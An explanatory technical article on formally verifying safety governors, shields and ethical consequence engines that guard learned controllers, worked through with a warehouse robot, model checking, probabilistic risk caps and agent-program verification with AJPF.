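# Formal verification of safety governors built around learned controllers

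## What a safety governor is and which parts of it can be verified

A safety governor is a component that sits between a learned controller and the machine it operates. The controller is usually a neural network that learned to choose actions from training data instead of following written rules. The governor checks each action the controller proposes and permits, replaces or vetoes it according to a rule that engineers stated in advance. Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to establish how a system behaves in every case its description allows, while testing only samples some of the cases. Engineers build governors largely because these methods can verify a small program written for one purpose but mostly can't verify a large neural network.

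Suppose a warehouse runs a robot that carries crates along aisles where people also walk. Four times a second, a learned route planner proposes the robot's next move: go on, slow down, turn into a side aisle or stop. The engineers want to keep the planner because it finds faster routes than they could write by hand, but the robot must never hit a person. They could try to prove that the planner never proposes a move that ends in a collision. Or they could assume that the planner might propose any move at any time, and prove a property of a governor placed behind it.

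### Why the planner itself resists proof

Many neural networks consist largely of units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, in which case the unit is "active", and zero otherwise. Once it is known which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a family of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm solves the linear part of the problem first. This produces bounds that often determine whether a unit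 is active, so the algorithm has to try both possibilities only for the remaining units. *Reluplex* also reports proofs of several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

Tools now run on graphics processors and accept much more varied networks, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem". Each task in their competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical property is that the network's answer stays the same for all images within a small distance of a given image. The warehouse engineers can't give a tool the property they care about, because nobody can write "a person is about to step out from behind that shelf" as a formula over pixel values. A collision also results from a series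 of moves and from what the person does between them, and a condition on one output captures little of that.

A smaller difficulty is that many verification algorithms treat numbers as exact reals, while networks compute with rounded ones. An input very close to a boundary can therefore violate a property in one arithmetic and satisfy it in the other. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules on counterexamples for this reason.

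Even a successful proof about the network would not cover the software and hardware it runs on. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out that networks rely on large frameworks such as PyTorch, whose developers did not follow safety-related programming practices, and on graphics processors whose response times vary widely. A correct command that arrives half a second late can still cause a collision. Nesti and colleagues therefore treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and focus on what surrounds it. This assumption is pessimistic, but retraining the network does not invalidate a safety argument that assumes nothing about it.

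### Simple components that guard complex ones

Control engineers worked on this problem before deep learning made it common. Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" in 2001 (Crenshaw, 2008). *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. In the example, engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but give it no means to add, delete or alter items, and then check in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

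A steering command cannot be checked on its own, because its merit depends on what happens next. In Sha's Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine, and before a command takes effect, the decision logic works out whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine stable from the resulting state. If the command might lead to instability, the logic rejects it and the simple controller takes over entirely. Otherwise the command goes through, even if nobody can say whether it was the right one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

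The check now depends on a prediction, as it does in the designs that came from robotics and machine learning. Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, taking the word "governor" from the device that regulated Watt's steam engine. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. It intercepts only commands that involve lethal force, and vetoes any that break a prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. For a command that passes, it predicts the collateral damage of different weapons, targeting patterns and release positions, and may change all of these to reduce the harm. Dennis and Fisher note that its developers assumed the system could identify targets accurately, and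 supplied that information up front in their case studies.

The "consequence engine" that Alan Winfield described in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) is a simulator inside a robot. It predicts the results of the robot's possible next moves and of people's movements. It can override more of the robot's behaviour than Arkin's governor can, since it can interrupt the robot's task to make it head off somebody walking towards a hole.

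A shield is a kind of governor that comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield automatically from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. Their algorithm treats safety as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model allows, and it finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever. A shield placed before the learner removes unsafe actions from the learner's options. A shield placed after the learner replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

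Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once switched, its inlet valve has to keep its setting for three seconds, and up to 2 litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank before the valve can be closed again. Because the violation would come three seconds after the mistake, a governor that checked only the present level would not prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a system with such a shield can break the rule only after the environment behaves in a way that the coarse model excludes.

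### One decision of the warehouse robot

The warehouse robot's governor has the same parts as these designs, and the engineers can obtain a different kind of evidence for each.

A decision begins when a laser scanner and a camera take measurements, which software turns into statements such as "person ahead, 5 metres". The evidence that these statements are correct is statistical. If the sensors detect all 3,000 people in a trial, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the sensors miss fewer than about one person in a thousand, provided the people and conditions in the trial were a fair sample of those in the warehouse.

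The planner then proposes its moves, ideally ranked, so that the governor can take the first acceptable one. The engineers don't need evidence that the proposals are good, but they must show that a fault in the planner cannot corrupt or delay the governor. Sha calls these properties protection and timeliness and lists them among the things to verify. Nesti and colleagues run the learned controller and the safety functions in two virtual machines on one chip, with a thin software layer (a hypervisor) that separates their memory and processing time. The governor treats a missed planner deadline as a failed proposal.

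Next the governor predicts what each move would lead to, using a world model, which can be a simulator, a table of probabilities or another neural network. A common mathematical form for the world model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states S, an initial state, a set of actions A, and a function P that gives, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s, a) over the next state. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each transition, which a governor can ignore. In the warehouse, a state might record which square metre of floor the robot occupies and which one the nearest person occupies. If somebody is standing at the end of a shelf, the action "go on" might lead with probability 0.9 to a state in which the person is still there and with probability 0.1 to one in which the person has stepped into the aisle. The next state depends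 only on the present state and the action, so the state has to include anything relevant about the past, such as the direction in which the person was walking.

The evidence for a world model differs between its parts. Engineers can calculate the robot's own motion fairly precisely from physics and confirm it with measurements on the warehouse floor. They estimated the figure of 0.1 for the person from observed behaviour, so its quality depends on how many people they watched and where.

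After prediction, the selection program takes the available moves with their predicted outcomes and returns the ones that the rule permits. Engineers can prove that it does this correctly because the program faces a limited number of distinct situations, which a computer can check one by one. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains that the number is limited because a high-level decision program reacts to alerts that are either on or off, such as a distance falling below a threshold, and rarely uses exact sensor values. Such a proof covers "the decisions the system makes, not its outcomes" (Fisher, *Verifiable Autonomy*, 2015).

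The robot's motor controller then executes the selected move. Speed and position vary continuously, so the cases cannot be checked one by one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead rely on mathematical analysis and simulated tests for this layer, and on tests in real environments for sensors, motors and brakes.

If the governor has vetoed every proposal, the fallback takes over. This is a simple action or controller kept ready, which for the warehouse robot is braking to a standstill. An aircraft would need something more elaborate. A fallback is often simple enough to analyse on paper, but it has to begin in time. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the governor permits "go on", the next chance to brake comes a quarter of a second later. The robot covers 0.5 metres before braking and another 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.25 seconds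 in all. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 2 metres in that time. The governor must therefore refuse "go on" whenever the gap is 3.5 metres or less, and every delay in sensing or computing adds to that distance. This calculation is a proof of a kind, but it assumes the braking rate and walking speed, so it is wrong if the floor is wet or the person runs.

### Model checking a program with four states

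Model checking automatically searches all possible executions of a program, or of a model of it, for a violation of a stated property. For example, a small selection program receives a report, "clear" or "person", in each cycle and issues a command, "go" or "stop". Its programmer wanted the robot to pause for one cycle before driving again after a stop.

| State | Latest report | Command | Next state if the report is "clear" | Next state if the report is "person" |
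|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear | go | A | B |
| B | person | stop | C | B |
| C | clear | stop (pause) | A | D |
| D | person | go | A | B |

Engineers state the property in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The operator G ("always") means that a condition holds at every step of an execution, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at the current step or a later one. The property here is G ¬(person ∧ go), which means that the program never issues "go" when the latest report is "person".

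The model checker starts in state A, lists the states that can follow it, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The path from A through B and C leads to D, which violates the property, so the checker returns that path as a counterexample. In A, the robot is driving. In B, a person appears and the robot stops. In C, the person walks off and the pause begins. In D, a second person steps out just as the pause ends, and the program issues "go". The programmer forgot to use the new report when leaving the pause. Tests in which one person crosses the aisle and doesn't come back would not have revealed this mistake.

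Changing one entry so that C leads to B when the report is "person" fixes the problem. A new search reaches only A, B and C, with two transitions out of each. This proves that D is unreachable for reports in any order and for any length of time, because every possible execution is a path through those three states. The proof concerns only reports, so a person whom the scanner misses does not count as a violation. The method's drawback is that each added variable multiplies the number of states. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations and forty make about a trillion, which is a good reason to keep the selection program small.

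A violation of the first property shows up at a particular step, but a violation of a property with "eventually" may not. The warehouse also wants the robot to get its work done, so it requires that after every stop the robot eventually drives again, written G(stop → F go). The repaired program fails this, and the counterexample is the endless execution A, B, B, B and so on, in which somebody stands in the aisle forever. At no step has the robot definitely broken the property, since the person might leave in the next cycle.

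A person who never moves is not a fault in the program, so the engineers add an assumption about the surroundings. The property holds only if *two* "clear" reports in a row keep recurring. If they assume only that single "clear" reports keep recurring, the model checker finds another endless execution, B, C, B, C and so on, in which someone steps back into the aisle during every pause. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use assumptions of this sort in their proofs and state them separately from the program, as claims about the world that other kinds of analysis have to support.

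## Stating which actions are permitted

The model checker could find the fault in the four-state program only because someone had specified a property for it to check. A governor likewise needs a rule for which actions to allow and which to block. Proving that the governor enforces this rule does not ensure safety if the rule is badly chosen. Rules for governors take five common forms.

| Form of rule | Example for the warehouse robot | Where it fits |
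|---|---|---|
| Ban on named actions | Never reverse while carrying a crate | The action is wrong in any circumstances, so the governor needs no prediction |
| Ban on predicted states | Block any move that could lead to the robot touching a person while it is moving | The harm depends on where the move leads |
| Ranking of outcomes | Prefer dropping a crate to hitting a shelf, and hitting a shelf to hitting a person | Every available move may do some harm |
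| Temporal-logic safety property | When a person is ahead, stop for that cycle and the next two | The order or timing of events matters |
| Cap on the probability of harm | Keep the chance of a collision during a shift below 1 in 1,000 | No useful move is entirely free of risk |

A ban on named actions is the easiest rule to verify, but it can't handle an action like "go on", which is harmless in an empty aisle and dangerous in a crowded one. Engineers can instead ban states by marking a set B of bad states in the world model. The governor then permits action a in state s only if P(s, a) assigns zero probability to every state in B.

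A ranking orders the predicted outcomes of the available actions, and the governor chooses the action with the least bad outcome, as Winfield's consequence engine does. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The aircraft therefore prefers an empty field to an empty public road, where it might damage infrastructure, and prefers the road to a field with people in it. A ranking always returns an option, which helps in an emergency. But if the field with people in it is the only option, the aircraft lands there, so a ranking alone can't support a claim that the machine never harms anyone.

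### Turning a temporal property into an automaton

The governor can't apply the rule about stopping for three cycles by looking only at the latest report. A "go" after a "clear" report may be right or wrong, depending on the two cycles before it. In temporal logic, where X means "in the next cycle", the rule is

G(person → (stop ∧ X stop ∧ X X stop)).

This rule is a safety property. As Alshiekh and colleagues define the term, every execution that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. An automaton recognises these beginnings by changing state as it reads each cycle's report and command. For this rule, the state only has to record how many more stops are due.

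| State | "clear" and go | "clear" and stop | "person" and stop | "person" and go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 due | 0 due | 0 due | 2 due | broken |
| 1 due | broken | 0 due | 2 due | broken |
| 2 due | broken | 1 due | 2 due | broken |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

If the reports are "person", "clear", "clear" and the robot stops twice and then goes, the automaton passes through "2 due" and "1 due" and ends in "broken".

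Engineers then pair each state of the world model with each state of the automaton. These pairs are the states of a combined model, so the ban on a pattern over time becomes a ban on every state that contains "broken". A world model with 10,000 states grows to at most 40,000. For the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, the combined model had 602 states.

Deadlines fit this form too. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. Once the time has run out, it is certain that the property has been violated. Without a deadline, "eventually reaches its target" is not a safety property. A governor can still keep the drone out of states from which it cannot reach the target, for instance because the battery is too low. Forcing the drone to make progress is harder, because the governor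 may interfere unnecessarily when the controller might have made progress by itself a little later.

### States from which the robot can stay safe

A governor that bans bad states but looks only one move ahead can let the robot reach a state from which a bad one is unavoidable. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres a second towards a crate 1.2 metres away in an aisle, and it needs 1 metre to stop. The governor permits it to continue for a quarter of a second because it will not hit the crate in that time. But this leaves a gap of only 0.7 metres, so the robot will now hit the crate even if it brakes as hard as it can. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that a robot's orientation or a nearby moving object can have the same effect as its speed.

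The governor should therefore keep the robot inside the set W of states from which it can stay safe forever. W is the largest set that contains no bad states and in which every state has at least one action that keeps the robot in W, whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues call W the "winning region", a term from game theory. Control engineers call the corresponding set the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever.

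Könighofer and colleagues compute W backwards from the bad states. The algorithm marks those states as dangerous, then repeatedly marks every state where each available action could lead to a dangerous state. It stops when there are no more states to mark. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the model.

For the robot and the crate, braking is always the safest move, so the calculation is short. Each braking cycle lowers the speed by 0.5 metres a second. The table gives the largest gap, in centimetres, at which a state counts as dangerous after each round.

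| Speed (metres a second) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 19 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 50 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 44 | 75 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

The first round finds only the states in which the next move ends in a collision. At full speed it takes four rounds to find the rest, because the robot needs four cycles to stop. The fifth round finds no more, so W consists of the states in which the gap is greater than v²/4 metres, where v is the speed. This is the usual braking distance, v²/(2u), for a braking rate u of 2 metres per second squared.

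Once W is known, the governor needs to check only one move ahead. At 1.2 metres it blocks "go on", which would leave 0.7 metres at a speed that requires more than 1 metre. It permits braking, which leaves 0.76 metres at a speed that requires 0.56 metres. "Go on" becomes permissible above 1.5 metres, and adding the 2 metres a person might walk gives the 3.5 metres calculated earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that such a governor blocks no more than it has to. For every action it blocks, they can construct an environment that fits the coarse model and in which the action could lead to a violation.

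The wording of the rule can determine whether W is empty. If the engineers banned all contact between robot and person, no state would be safe forever, because a person could always walk into a stationary robot. The rule in the first table therefore prohibits contact only while the robot is moving. A stationary robot can then satisfy the rule forever by staying still.

For machines with many continuous variables, W can be too hard to compute. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) instead starts from a fixed fallback, such as full braking, and uses the set of states from which this fallback brings the machine to rest without a violation. This set may be smaller than W, but engineers have to analyse only one simple controller. Sha's decision logic similarly checks whether the trusted controller could still recover.

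### Capping the probability of harm

The backward computation gives the same weight to every possible outcome, however unlikely. If a person might be standing behind any shelf, the robot may have to crawl past all of them. A cap on the probability of harm allows some risk so that the robot can do useful work.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action a in a state s as

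risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · V(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state within the remaining h − 1 steps that any way of acting can achieve. Their shield permits an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold, and in one of their examples the horizon h is 15 steps and the threshold 0.05.

This calculation assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the present action, but the shield applies the same allowance again at the next step. The warehouse robot makes 1,000 decisions in just over four minutes. If each resulting action independently carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in that time is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

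Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with an MDP in which the probability of harm within four steps must not exceed 0.1. A controller meets this bound if it takes the risky action B at most once. A shield that caps the risk of each action separately permits B at every step, because a safe continuation always remains, so a controller that takes B every time breaks the bound. They still prefer this design, since a shield that accounts for earlier risks is harder to compute and blocks actions because of dangers that have already passed without harm.

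Dividing the total allowance among the actions gives a valid bound, since the probability of at least one collision can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. But the robot makes 115,200 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Keeping the total below 1 in 1,000 would require a risk of less than 1 in 100 million per decision, while the sensor trial with 3,000 people could support a figure of only about 1 in 1,000.

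A budget is more flexible. The governor keeps a running total of the risk each action adds compared with the safest one, and once the total reaches the allowance for the shift, the governor permits only the safest actions. If the total stays within the allowance in every possible course of events, the probability of harm is at most the unavoidable risk at the start plus the allowance. The drawback, which Könighofer and colleagues describe, is that the allowance can run out early. A robot that has passed many people without incident in the morning may have to move very slowly all afternoon.

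Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, observe that in some states every action is risky, so a fixed threshold would block them all. Their shield instead uses a relative threshold, blocking any action whose risk is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. This doesn't bound the total risk either. And in states where some action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk at all.

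### No shield can both guarantee a bound and leave every safe policy alone

A policy specifies what the controller does in every situation it might reach. With a bound of zero, a shield built from W makes every policy safe and never interferes with one that was already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that guaranteeing both is impossible in general for any bound strictly between 0 and 1.

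Their counterexample has five states. In the warehouse version, the robot starts in one state and reaches a left or right junction with probability 0.5 each. At either junction it can wait, which always ends safely, or drive on, which always ends in a collision. The bound on the probability of a collision is 0.5.

| At the left junction | At the right junction | Probability of a collision | Within the bound? |
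|---|---|---|---|
| wait | wait | 0 | yes |
| drive on | wait | 0.5 | yes |
| wait | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

Suppose a controller proposes to drive on at the left junction. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the safe policy in the second row. If it permits the move, it must block driving on at the right junction, because otherwise it would permit the policy in the last row, which is certain to collide. But blocking that move interferes with the safe policy in the third row. The robot reaches only one junction in a single run, so the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done at the other.

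The proof requires the shield to work for every controller without any information about the controller's policy. Engineers could avoid the theorem's conclusion only if they could calculate what the planner would do at the other junction.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields with weaker guarantees. Their optimistic shield permits every safe policy. It multiplies the risk each choice adds by the probability of having reached that point. Driving on at the left junction gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the bound, and driving on at the right junction gives the same. The shield permits both, so a reckless controller is still certain to collide. It does guarantee that the choices in any single run are compatible with some safe policy.

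The pessimistic shield guarantees the bound for every controller. It calculates as if the controller took the most dangerous action at every point outside the present run, so it blocks driving on at both junctions. Heck and colleagues proved that it intervenes only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. This restricts its interventions only weakly, and in their experiments the shield was as strict as a complete ban.

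Heck and colleagues call a shield between these saturated if it guarantees the bound and couldn't permit any further policy without breaking it. In the example, one saturated shield permits driving on at the left junction only, and another at the right junction only. Neither is more permissive than the other, so somebody has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, and their algorithm approaches one by starting with only the safest actions and going through a log of the controller's choices. It adds a choice if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield permits stays within the bound. The order matters, because useless choices added early can use up the risk that the bound allows. The algorithm can also run during operation, but a newly added choice must wait until the next run of the task, because they proved that adding choices in the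 middle of a run can break the guarantee.

In one of their drone-delivery tests, a controller that ignored safety had a 24 per cent chance of reaching a bad state, above the bound of 20 per cent. A complete ban on risk removed the danger but permitted only 21 per cent of the controller's choices. A shield with a fixed allowance for each action permitted every choice and left the risk at 24 per cent. The shield built from a log permitted 66 per cent of choices and kept the risk at 20 per cent. These shields assume that the MDP's probabilities are exactly right. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) obtains a strict guarantee by adding information to the state, but it also requires the safety dynamics to be known.

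For the warehouse, the engineers should keep the bound and accept some needless interference, since an unnecessary stop costs a few seconds.

### When the rule permits no action

A governor built from W always has a permitted action if the robot starts inside W and the environment behaves as the model allows. It can have none if someone switches the robot on outside W or a person runs faster than the model assumes. A fixed cap on risk can also exclude every action in a crowded aisle. The rule therefore has to specify what the governor does when no action is permitted.

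When no action meets the threshold, Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Pranger and Könighofer build the second option into one type of shield, which then permits the actions with the lowest risk. This works when the risks differ. But in the example with the crate, once the robot is 0.7 metres away at full speed, every action ends in a collision and has a risk of 1. The shield then permits both braking and driving on at full speed, because the risk reflects only how likely a collision is, not how hard the impact will be.

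The warehouse robot should simply brake, which also avoids relying on predictions from a world model that may have failed. An aircraft needs a ranking by severity for these cases, like the one for the emergency landing.

### Checking that the rule is the right one

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property to verify in a system that reasons about right and wrong. One is that the program implements its rule correctly, for instance that it always chooses the least bad option according to the ranking. The other is that the rule itself is right, which engineers check against scenarios with a known correct answer. For the aircraft, Dennis and Fisher had a model checker go through every combination of available landing sites and confirm that the program made the choice they wanted.

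A program can pass the first kind of check and fail the second. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose program followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the program, applying the principle correctly, ruled out evacuation. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved these values without noticing the problem, so approval by the people affected can't replace verification. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate side effect of the lights.

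A rule can also hold without constraining anything. The property G(person → (stop ∧ X stop ∧ X X stop)) is true of every execution in which the report "person" never occurs. If the detection software sends "human" instead, the robot never has to stop and the model checker still confirms the property. A cap on probability can fail in the same way if the engineers forget to mark the bad states, because every action then has a risk of zero and passes. Dennis and Fisher deliberately include in each policy one principle that is always satisfied, and rank any real violation as worse.

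The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has an empty case of this kind. Their algorithm counts the game as won once the environment does something the coarse model excludes. From then on every action counts as safe, so the shield stops blocking anything once its predictions have proved wrong. An engineer who uses this construction has to add a separate instruction to brake in that case.

To find an accidentally empty rule, engineers can use the model checker to try to prove that the rule's condition never occurs, here G ¬person. The proof should fail, with a counterexample in which a person appears in front of the robot. Engineers can then follow that execution and confirm that the governor blocks "go on".

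## Model checking the program that selects actions

The table for the four-state program was a model that somebody had to turn into code. If the programmer mistypes one entry, the proof about the table no longer applies to the robot. Engineers can avoid this risk by searching the executions of the program itself. Researchers have done this for several governors with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

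### Running the program along every path

AJPF builds on Java Pathfinder, a virtual machine (software that runs compiled Java programs) made for verification. When an execution could continue in more than one way, for instance because the program draws a random number, Java Pathfinder stores the program's state, follows one continuation, and later returns to the stored state to follow the next. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already examined, so the search can end even if the program would run forever.

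AJPF adapts this search to BDI agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement stored in the program's memory, such as "person ahead", and it may be false. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals on which the program is currently working. Gwendolen is a programming language for such agents. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of plans, each with a trigger, a guard and a body. The warehouse robot might have this one:

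`+person : {B moving} <- brake, +stopping;`

The new belief "person" triggers the plan. The plan's guard requires the program to hold the belief "moving" as well. If it does, the program issues the brake command and then stores the belief "stopping".

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run, but does so before operation, so the check doesn't slow the robot down. The check itself is slow because executing a real program along every path usually takes much longer than searching a simplified model of it.

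### Properties about the program's reasons

AJPF's properties combine temporal logic with operators that refer to the agent's internal state. B(f) means that the agent believes f or that f follows from its beliefs, and A(f) means that f is the agent's latest action. Other operators cover goals, intentions and percepts. A percept is a fact that an observer could perceive in the agent's surroundings, whether or not the agent believes it.

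With the new operators, engineers can check that the program never chooses a move it believes is unsafe. Unlike a proof that the robot never hits a person, this check needs no model of the warehouse. What it implies for the people there depends on whether the program's beliefs are true. Fisher points out that such a proof also covers why the system made its decision.

The "why" is useful when a robot may break a rule for a good reason. Suppose that the warehouse robot may leave its route only to help somebody in danger. The engineers can state this as

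G(A(leave route) → B(person in danger)).

A test that records only the robot's movements might miss a fault here, because a robot could leave its route for a bad reason and happen to pass someone who needed help.

The wording of such a property also determines what the robot may do when a sensor fails. G(A(go) → ¬B(person)) forbids the robot to drive when the program believes a person is present, while G(A(go) → B(clear)) allows it to drive only when the program believes the way is clear. If the detection software crashes, the program may hold neither belief, and only the first property would then let the robot drive on. Engineers should therefore use the second.

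### Supplying every combination of inputs

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes how to check an agent without modelling the world around it. Engineers first go through the program and list every input it can receive. They then write a small "verification environment" that replaces the sensors and supplies a random selection from the list whenever the program reads its inputs. Because the model checker Java Pathfinder follows every possible result of a random draw, the check covers every combination of inputs in every order. Any property that holds in this check holds however the world behaves, as long as the list is complete. Finally, the engineers add assumptions about the world as separate logical statements and derive stronger conclusions from them.

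One example is a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. Its only sensor input is whether it can see a person in its current square. AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

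Neither result guarantees a rescue. Dennis and colleagues used a theorem prover to confirm that the robot eventually finds the person, but they had to assume that the sensor reports a person exactly when one is in the same square, that the robot is where it believes it is, and that the person stays put. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other.

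Assumptions of this kind also let engineers combine model checking with other kinds of proof. Another group had proved that cars which keep a certain distance never collide. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent that also tried to reach the speed limit and followed the British rules for overtaking, and they proved that it accelerates only when it has the belief "safe". The added behaviour therefore does not break the distance rule, provided that other software computes "safe" correctly. AJPF even checked inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, since a faulty sensor could report them.

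The method found errors in a program for controlling satellites that fly in formation. The program's developers had not written it with verification in mind, but they had tested it in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that introduced hardware faults, and on a physical test rig. AJPF still found cases that the program did not handle. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster broke again just after the satellite had repaired it. The developers added plans for both.

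The table gives the size of some of these checks, which were run on a laptop with two processor cores. Each state pairs a state of the program with a state of the automaton for the property.

| What the satellite program eventually believes | Failures and changes allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It is holding its position | Thruster x may break, but switching fuel lines always repairs it | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
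| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster | Any of the three thrusters may break | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| All satellites have moved from a square into a line | The formation changes, but no thruster breaks | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds |

### Inputs missing from the list

In the second row of the table, only thruster x can break. Dennis and colleagues wanted to include thrusters y and z, but the automaton for the property became too large to build in a reasonable time. The proof therefore doesn't cover a satellite whose thruster y breaks. Dennis and colleagues print the list of inputs next to each result, so readers can notice the omission. Anyone judging a verification claim should ask for this list and compare it with everything the perception software and other programs can send.

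Dennis and colleagues used the code of the other satellites to work out which messages a satellite could receive, so their proofs do not cover corrupted messages or messages from an unknown sender. They also treated reasoning as instantaneous and let the inputs change only when the agent acted, so the proofs do not cover information that arrives while the agent is deciding.

The proof about the four-state program has a gap of the same kind. Its table has columns for the reports "clear" and "person" but none for a cycle in which no report arrives, perhaps because the scanner's cable has come loose. The engineers should add this third input and check the program again. They should also make the governor brake and write a log entry whenever it receives an input that is not on the list, so that any input they overlooked shows up as an unexplained stop.

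### The two rules of the consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied the same method to a governor, Winfield's consequence engine, using his scenario of a person walking towards a hole. Winfield's robots ran a Python program, which AJPF can't check, so they had to rewrite the engine on top of AJPF's Java toolkit. They built the whole prototype in less than a week.

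The new engine has two rules. "Model Applicable Actions" sends each available action to the world model, which returns a list of predicted outcomes. Each outcome names an actor and what happens to it, for example (human, hole) if a person falls into the hole. "Evaluating Outcomes" then filters the actions using the severity of each outcome (0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole) and an order of priority among the actors, here humans before robots.

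For an actor h and an action a, the engine adds up the severities of everything the world model predicts for that actor:

score(h, a) = Σ severity(o), summed over the outcomes o predicted for h.

The program keeps the actions with the lowest score for the highest-priority actor. From these, it keeps the ones with the lowest score for the next actor, and so on in order of priority.

Suppose that a person is walking towards the hole and the robot has three available actions.

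| Action | Outcome for the person | Person's score | Outcome for the robot | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on to the goal | falls into the hole | 10 | safe | 0 |
| Block the person's way | collision | 4 | collision | 4 |
| Block the person's way by a path across the hole | collision | 4 | collision and falls into the hole | 14 |

The engine first compares the person's scores. The lowest is 4, so it discards "go on". It then compares the robot's scores for the two remaining actions and keeps the one that scores 4. The robot blocks the person's way without falling into the hole. If several actions pass all the filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

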